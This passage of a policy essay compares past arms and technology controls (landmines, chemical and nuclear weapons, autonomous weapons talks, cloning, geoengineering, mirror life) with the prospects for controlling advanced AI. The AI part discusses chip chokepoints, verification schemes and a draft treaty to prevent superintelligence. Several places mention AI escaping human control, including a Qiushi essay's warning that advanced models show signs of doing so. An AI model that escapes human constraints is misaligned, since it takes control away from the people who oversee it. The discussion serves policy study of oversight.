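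These withdrawals are strong evidence for the sceptics. Russia had never joined the treaty, so its neighbours had given up mines while Russia had not. In the two-state model, that is worthwhile only if some other benefit of membership exceeds *d*, the loss from being the side without the weapon. For mines, *d* depends on the chance of war. If a country would lose 50 by having no mines in a war, *d* is 0.5 when the chance of war is 1% and 5 when it is 10%. A government that values the reputation it gets from membership at 2 would stay in the first case and leave in the second.

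Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. Its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against the weapons. Norway had played a leading part in creating both bans, so it had more to lose by leaving. It perhaps also had less need of mines, because its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

The treaty also had some effect on the states that later left it. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining, and it would almost certainly have kept them otherwise. The effect lasted for more than a decade, until the danger of war rose.

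### Can stigma restrain a useful weapon?

Gupta and colleagues describe bans as moral judgements that mark those who refuse them as deviants. In the two-state model, stigma adds a penalty *s* for using or building a weapon, so joint restraint is an equilibrium when *p*₁*L* + *s* > *a*. A strong enough stigma could protect a ban even if the weapon is useful and poses no shared danger.

Richard Price (1997) argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* that stigma also affects how useful a weapon seems. The Hague declaration set gas apart from other weapons before armies had any experience of it, and officials kept treating it as a special case. Many armies therefore neglected to train and equip themselves for gas warfare, which made gas less useful to them when war came. If so, the limited usefulness that sceptics see as the cause of restraint was partly a result of the stigma.

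American conduct supports Price to some extent. In 1926 the Senate declined to approve the Geneva Protocol after the army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, so some American officers thought gas was worth keeping. By 1945 Japan could do little to strike back at the United States. American planners considered using gas on Iwo Jima, where the defenders were dug into caves and tunnels, but President Roosevelt had promised not to use it first. Nearly 7,000 Americans died in the battle. Fear of retaliation may still have mattered, because Japan could have used gas against American allies in China.

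British records from 1944 suggest otherwise. Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and told them to ignore moral objections. They advised against it because gas could slow the Allied advance and would expose British cities to retaliation. Germany had nerve gas and Britain did not, but German experts wrongly suspected the Allies had it too.

Nina Tannenwald (2007) makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo*. Deterrence cannot fully explain why the United States never used them after 1945 against opponents that had none, such as North Vietnam or Iraq in 1991. Her best evidence comes from officials who resented the restraint. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the world saw a false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, and he wanted to break it down. He would not have needed to if the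 distinction had no effect.

But American leaders had practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons too. In Korea they saw few suitable targets and wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Europe. In 1991 conventional weapons were enough to defeat Iraq.

Surveys give less support to the idea of a nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. The greater the nuclear strike's advantage in destroying the target, the more people chose it. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino found that about 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers in a ground war. People answering a survey do not bear the consequences, and a president may feel far more restrained. But the results suggest that voters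 would not reliably punish a president who broke the taboo.

Stigma has also done more to limit the use of nuclear weapons than to limit their possession. Governments that would be condemned for using the bomb still gain status and security from owning it.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons had achieved little by 2021. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Trager contrasts autonomous weapons with gas and germs because armies expect autonomous weapons to become more useful. They may eventually hit targets precisely while keeping their operators out of danger.

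Autonomous weapons are also already in use. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In a related use of AI, the American military had a chatbot identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Washington Post*.

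Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from an existing draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority of its members. At the CCW review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The group also counts 130 supporters of a binding agreement in general and about a dozen opponents (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

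Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. None of them is a leading military power. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary ones, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes countries with the technology as "reluctant to have their hands tied".

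The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so the few opponents could weaken the text as well as block it. In September 2026 an expert group finished a report that was meant to be the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States, Russia and others had it narrowed, removing references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. References to predictability and reliability were also removed. According to InternetUA, the cuts included a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before an attack. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

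The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired one of its committees, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A majority backed the plan. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the plan was scaled back on the final night of talks.

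The plan for a binding protocol became a plan for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the text still committed states to negotiating an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the commitment to negotiate and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

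The 128 members adopted this version on 21 November. Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Under an earlier draft, the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only where necessary. If the experts return to that idea, they could produce the kind of treaty Downs and his co-authors describe, which governments comply with easily because it requires almost nothing new.

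Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, an option Human Rights Watch (2021) suggested after the previous review conference. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the review conference failed (Al-Monitor 2026). Without a Russian or American veto, such a treaty could contain real prohibitions, but at first it would mostly bind states that don't lead in the technology. It would have to rely on stigma to influence states outside it, as the mine treaty does, and Russia's neighbours have shown how quickly governments can disregard that stigma when they fear a war.

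Trager proposes a bargain closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep advanced autonomous weapons and help stop other states from getting them, and states that went without them would receive security guarantees. These powers would then have a reason to enforce the rules. But Trager accepts that it may be impossible to stop simple AI from spreading in small drones, so the bargain would work best for weapons that only a few states can build, such as large coordinated swarms.

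## Is a technology easier to control early or late?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Armies were already using autonomous weapons when governments agreed in November 2026 to work on a text about them. Ten years earlier the weapons would have been easier to give up, but it would have been harder to say which rules would matter.

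### How serious is the dilemma?

Collingridge blamed the rising cost of control on entrenchment, as people build their businesses and habits around a technology. He advised governments to prefer technologies that are cheap to correct, such as many small power plants instead of a few huge ones that take years to build. He also thought competition made the problem worse, because firms or states competing to perfect one technology stop considering alternatives. This makes his advice hard for a government in an arms race to follow.

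The dilemma does not always apply. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar, foreseeable ways: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." States could ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely because people already understood what a laser does to an eye. Control is harder when scientists must first discover how a technology does harm. Manufacturers had sold CFCs for about forty years before chemists worked out what they did to ozone.

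Late control can also succeed. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers reduce emissions. But the article accepts that this counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. If the first serious accident could be a catastrophe, governments cannot wait to learn from accidents what to regulate.

### Why rules harden without changing

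*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) applies the dilemma to relations between states. When a technology is new, governments don't know what it will do or how much money it will make, so they struggle to decide what they want from a treaty. States also disagree, because the few that have the technology care mostly about its benefits and the rest care mostly about its harms. For example, countries that export genetically modified crops want rules that ease trade, while countries without such an industry want precautions.

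Both obstacles shrink as research answers questions and the technology spreads. Meanwhile, the rules become harder to change as industries and institutions come to depend on the technology, an effect called lock-in. The weak early rules add to lock-in because negotiators build on them instead of starting again. Rabitz therefore expects rules to become more binding over time while their content barely changes.

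Rabitz's example of a mature technology is nuclear power. The IAEA issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. By 2024, 32 countries had working reactors and experts knew much more about accidents, waste and costs, which should have made agreement easier. States did adopt binding treaties after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but the first two dealt only with the aftermath of accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 largely turned existing technical guidance into law. Its rules on reporting and review are weak, and its provision on closing unsafe reactors is vague. Rabitz infers that lock-in was strong enough to persist even after Chernobyl.

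Concern for sovereignty could also explain these facts, since governments may dislike foreign oversight of their power stations regardless of the technology's age. The weak treaties may also have done less damage than Rabitz supposes. The UCLA article calls nuclear safety a success because operators built precautions into their equipment and routines. It cites an estimate that radiation from Chernobyl will eventually kill about 4,000 people, compared with 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone.

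Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, is Rabitz's example of a new technology. A handful of industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Other countries want a share of the technology or protection from it, while the United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies or weaken their intellectual property. The results so far are mostly non-binding, such as guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Early rules can also go out of date. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that advances in making DNA and RNA are undermining oversight based on particular organisms and genetic sequences.

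The Montreal Protocol fits the theory badly. CFCs were entrenched by the 1980s, yet in about five years states moved from a treaty that required no cuts to an agreement on a complete phase-out, partly because the main producers could profit from substitutes. Rabitz accepts that outcomes vary with the technology and the design of the agreement. He presents his two cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often the pattern holds.

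### What happens as the technology spreads

As more states become able to make a technology, their interests in controlling it move closer together. But chokepoints also disappear, so an agreement has to cover more actors and prevents less. Suppose that over twenty years the chance of an agreement rises from 10% to 90%, while the share of the danger that an agreement could remove falls from 90% to 10%. Multiplying the two gives the expected reduction in danger. The last column shows the result if nobody expects to gain from the technology, so that the chance of an agreement is 80% throughout.

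| Year | Chance of agreement | Danger an agreement could remove | Expected reduction | Expected reduction if nobody wants the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 72% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 21% | 56% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 15 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 9% | 8% |

With these invented numbers, the best time to negotiate over a technology that some states want is halfway through, and even then the expected reduction is only a quarter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came at roughly that point. By 1968 the American monopoly that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan had long since ended, and both superpowers wanted to stop the bomb spreading, but bomb material was still hard to make. If no state wants the technology, waiting only makes control less effective.

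### Human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, governments widely agreed that nobody should clone a baby. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain and Belgium wanted to allow. Neither side would accept the other's version, and in November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

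In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, wording that each government could interpret in its own way. The UCLA article lists cloning among the technologies whose single name covers activities with very different risks. Nearly all governments agreed about cloning babies, but using the same name for cloning embryos helped turn that agreement into a dispute over embryos.

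Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, but the declaration probably did little to prevent one. Many countries ban human cloning under their own laws, and a 1998 Council of Europe protocol binds the states that have ratified it. Cloning was also unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), and few people wanted a cloned child.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying sulphur particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. No government has used it. Gupta and colleagues report that more than 490 academics, supported by over 1,900 civil society organisations, want states to agree never to use it. They worry about damage to the ozone layer and regional climates, and about governments treating it as an excuse not to cut emissions.

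Gupta and colleagues look for precedents in earlier bans. A 1977 convention forbids states from using changes to the environment as a weapon, and a 1991 protocol forbids mining in Antarctica. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have also decided that, except for small, controlled studies, geoengineering should not take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the risks. The decision is not binding, and the United States does not belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

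The closest precedent concerns ocean fertilisation, the adding of nutrients such as iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008, members of the treaties on dumping waste at sea agreed, in another non-binding resolution, to prohibit it except for legitimate research. In 2012 a private company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada anyway. The next year members adopted a binding amendment, which Gupta and colleagues consider more permissive. When they wrote in 2024, only six states had ratified it and it was not in force.

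These precedents are fairly weak, because hardly anyone was ready to mine Antarctica and armies had found little use for changing the weather. Solar geoengineering might cool the planet quickly, and a government facing deadly heat could want that very much. States therefore disagree about whether it is a danger or a remedy. At the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024, Switzerland withdrew a proposal for international work on solar geoengineering because governments could not agree on it.

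Waiting would be risky too. If a state sprayed particles for decades and then stopped, the warming they had masked would return within years, so lock-in would be physical as well as political. Governments can come to depend on a technology before it exists on a large scale. Rabitz observes that most already count on machines and other large systems to remove carbon dioxide from the air later this century.

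### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse them all. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. For the same reason, a living mirror bacterium might escape immune systems and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

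In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). Some of these scientists had been trying to make one, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. European, American and Chinese funders had backed such projects as recently as 2019 (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

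Others soon supported the warning. Germany's biosafety committee examined the analysis independently in 2025 and endorsed its main findings. Nearly 100 experts signed a similar statement that February, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias. Several American funders have said they will not pay for the work, The Biologist reports, whereas Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria.

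Mirror life is very hard to create for now. WHO thinks it is at least a decade away, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, give a range of 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that spending $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might bring it sooner. Access could become much easier after the first success, because others could copy the method. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore argue that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, and they expect few reliable warning signs before then.

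Governments have unusually little to lose by not making mirror bacteria. WHO sees few likely benefits, since chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria, and a weapon that spread through the biosphere would also reach the country that released it. In the two-state model, both the advantage *a* of racing alone and the loss *d* from being left behind are close to zero. This is why Kalra and colleagues can recommend that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. Few governments would accept the same advice about a weapon that could win wars. Kalra and colleagues also warn that someone might reject the scientists' fears or believe that the organism would be a controllable weapon.

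Scientists still disagree about what to forbid. Some would ban mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines a mirror cell would need to build its proteins. But mirror ribosomes could also make mirror drugs, so a ban will be harder if drug companies come to rely on them. At a meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. The UN's scientific advisers have suggested a global forum to define the limits, according to United Nations University.

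### Restraint without treaties

Much early restraint has come from scientists and the people who fund them. Research is easier to control than products already on sale, according to the UCLA article, because it often depends on public money and the researchers tend to know one another. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that joined genes from different species, then resumed them under safety rules from the American agency that funded much of the work. From 2014 to 2017 the United States paused funding for certain experiments that could make the flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Private funders can set conditions too. Those that sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review the biosecurity of projects before funding them.

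| Technology | What states agreed | What else held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Joining genes, 1974–75 | Nothing | A pause by scientists |
| Human cloning | A non-binding UN declaration and a binding European protocol | National laws, frequent failures, little demand |
| Mining in Antarctica | A binding ban | The cost of mining there |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding decision | Public opposition, doubts about side effects |
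| Mirror life | No specific agreement | Scientists, funders, technical difficulty |

Scientists and funders can act faster than diplomats, but they can't stop someone who ignores them and has another source of money. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to edit the genes of future children before safety questions were settled. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, a penalty no scientific society could impose. Three scientific and advocacy societies were still asking for restraint in *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025).

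Binding early bans, such as those on Antarctic mining and blinding lasers, have mostly covered things that few governments urgently wanted. Few urgently want mirror life now, but a government that found a use for it would have a reason to resist a ban. Cuéllar and colleagues want funders to make pledges first and governments to follow with binding rules. Kalra and colleagues note that treaties and laws take a long time to finish, so they would start work on them at the same time as quicker measures.

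## Where does advanced AI stand on risk, access and verification?

In late 2026, advanced AI only partly meets the conditions for control. The American and Chinese governments both call it dangerous, but each worries at least as much about the other's progress. Governments also expect AI to make them richer and stronger, whereas they would lose almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria. Only a few companies can build the best models, though other developers match them within months. Satellites can find the largest data centres but can't show what the computers inside are doing.

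Companies create these models by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, a process called training. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The most ambitious proposals for a control agreement aim to prevent superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, because its makers might be unable to control it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so American statements about SI don't necessarily concern that danger.

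### What the two governments say

President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but opposed global rules that might stifle it. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sees an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

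The Chinese government speaks more readily of a common danger. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi says the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay probably makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise, though it isn't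 a negotiating position.

The two stories that Nathan Sears described, a threat to humanity and a threat from a rival, can appear in the same document. A warning about a shared danger is easy to dismiss when it comes with a plan to hold one side back. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development on safety grounds. He wrote that this would eventually require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook".

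Neither the US nor the Chinese government denies the danger of AI, so the prospects for agreement are better than in 1946, when Stalin seems never to have considered that the bomb might threaten humanity. But both governments also see AI as a source of military and economic power. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

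### How worried are the public and the experts?

In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). AP-NORC found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

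These answers don't show how much people would give up for safety. In the 1980s, Americans worried about nuclear war without treating it as urgent. Opinion also differs between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Countries may therefore disagree about whether a treaty is a precaution or a lost opportunity.

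Experts disagree widely about the risk from advanced AI. In September, ABC News reported that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at about 10%. Analysts it interviewed agreed that such an event would devastate both countries but disagreed about how likely it was. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will determine its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They recommend making society more resilient, which governments can do without an agreement with a rival.

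In the two-state model, racing alone stops being worthwhile when *p*₁*L* exceeds *a*. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should hold back, if its rival does, when its loss from a catastrophe would be more than 10 times its gain from winning. At 0.1%, the loss would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain. Extinction might be a large enough loss in either case. But a minister who thinks extinction is impossible will compare the prize with much smaller harms, and Trump's remark about who "wins" suggests he thinks the prize is enormous.

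Governments also lack the kind of evidence that helped with nuclear fallout. Scientists in any country could measure strontium-90 in milk, but nobody can measure the chance that a model not yet built will escape control. Nobody knows either how capable a model would have to be to do so. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when players faced this kind of uncertainty about where the danger threshold lay.

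### Access to the frontier and access to last year's abilities

Few organisations have the inputs needed to build one of the best models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it prints their circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A developer also needs a data centre to run the chips. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, whose computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is enough power for several hundred thousand chips. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models available to the public.

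Using abilities that were new a year ago is much easier, because some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores, and the gap can be wider for particular skills. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The developers of closed models also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the true frontier.

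The cost of using a given ability is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The cost of some abilities has fallen even faster. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

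These figures measure what it costs to use a model, not to train a better one. Someone who can run last year's model for a few dollars would still need a data centre for that training.

| | Building the best model | Using last year's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A very large number of advanced chips | A server, or rented time on one |
| Who can do it | A few companies | Any competent company, and many individuals |
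| Can governments reverse it? | They can stop a project that is under way | They can't recall weights that people have downloaded |
| Who would have to join an agreement | Mainly the United States, China and the chip suppliers | Nearly every government |

How hard advanced AI is to access depends on which danger is at issue. If catastrophe would come from a superintelligence that only the largest projects could create, access is about as hard as it was for nuclear weapons, and two governments could do most of what is needed. If the danger is that AI helps someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, access looks more like it does for biotechnology. A document from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could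 not stop a group that already had the model's weights.

The two problems are connected, because capabilities limited to the most advanced models today become widely available the next year. An agreement that stopped work on stronger models would therefore also limit what could spread later. But it would have to cover the companies that publish their models' weights. Otherwise, those companies would catch up with the leaders within a few months and could then overtake them.

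### One country's chokepoint

The United States already uses chips as a chokepoint against China, though not as part of an agreement with it. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China can buy, with a licence, is still Nvidia's second-tier H200.

Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting chips, such as Nvidia's, in foreign data centres, which let them train models without importing anything. On 16 November 2026, the American government announced a rule to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

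If the rule works, it will show how much control over AI comes from restricting access to chips. Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* (November 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). That would also delay the best open-weight models, since Moonshot publishes them.

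However, a government that uses a chokepoint against a rival gives the rival a reason to build its own supply. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, any agreement will have to cover two separate supply chains, and the Chinese government will have less to gain from being allowed to buy American chips. The nuclear suppliers were in a stronger position because both superpowers belonged to the group and wanted to keep others out.

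The restrictions also increase distrust. China accuses the United States of trying to monopolize AI, and the United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new chip rule is one test of the two countries' improving relations. So far the United States has used the restrictions mainly to stay ahead, but in principle it could offer access to chips as a reward for joining an agreement, much as members of the Montreal Protocol traded CFCs only with one another.

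### Can anyone check?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone", where states need close inspections but cannot tolerate them. The same model can help a bank write software and help an army choose targets, so its purpose is hard to see from outside. AI is also spreading through economies and armed forces, so an inspector checking how a country used it would learn much else about that country. Inspections could also expose a model's weights, and a thief who copied them would have the model without needing to build it, unlike someone who had only seen a missile.

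One reply is that an agreement could limit the scale of training for any purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. They would need to know only where the chips were and how much training they had done. Chips come from a few factories, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment of the biggest data centres. The superpowers used a similar shortcut in SALT I, limiting missile launchers instead of missiles.

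*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to catch violations. Some, such as satellite images, customs records and energy monitoring, need no permission from the suspected state. Others involve inspections of data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their location.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, because the same chips can train new models or run existing ones. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how declared chips are used. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors could test whether the recorded training would produce the saved weights. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for forbidden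 training, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre was.

But inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory. Many chips already in use have no such record. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China, PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Any smuggled chips probably include some of those that inspectors would most want to find.

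### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more dangerous AI while letting people keep using existing, safe applications. The agreement is designed for parties that don't trust one another, so most of its rules include ways to check compliance.

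| What the draft restricts | How the parties would check |
|---|---|
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which must be in declared sites | Tracking of chips from the factory, inspections and national intelligence |
| Training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, which it bans, or more than 10²², which it allows only under supervision | Monitoring of what the declared chips do |
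| Research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify | Interviews, protection for whistle-blowers, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites |

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than about a twentieth of the calculations OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train.

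The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ calculations, so a group of chips small enough to escape registration could hardly break the ban by itself. The same sixteen chips could reach 10²², where supervision begins, in about 18 days, so the supervised range is harder to police than the ban.

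The draft also tries to stop research into more efficient training methods, because they would undermine its limits. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ calculations would need only one twenty-seventh as many, and the 16 chips could train it in about 67 days. The limits would have to keep falling, and would eventually cover equipment too common to register.

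A restriction on research into better training methods would be the hardest part to verify. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 20 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary office building, but inspectors can at least find them, whereas a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics. Interviews and whistle-blowers would help expose a large secret project, but even one the size of Biopreparat can stay hidden for years. Governments would also have to tell scientists what they may not study, which many would resist for reasons unrelated to any rival.

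Inspections would also involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because a data centre may serve a defence ministry and thousands of private companies at the same time. The parties would need a way to check compliance without exposing other secrets, as the INF Treaty's missile sensor did. Shavit's records might make this possible for AI, provided both governments trusted the chips that produced them.

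In its creators' view in 2025, the draft would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but advances in AI could make it less effective, and governments lacked the political will to adopt it. The largest projects are unusually easy to find because of the chips they use, which supports part of the creators' case against the dead zone. The case becomes weaker as the projects that matter get smaller.

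### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

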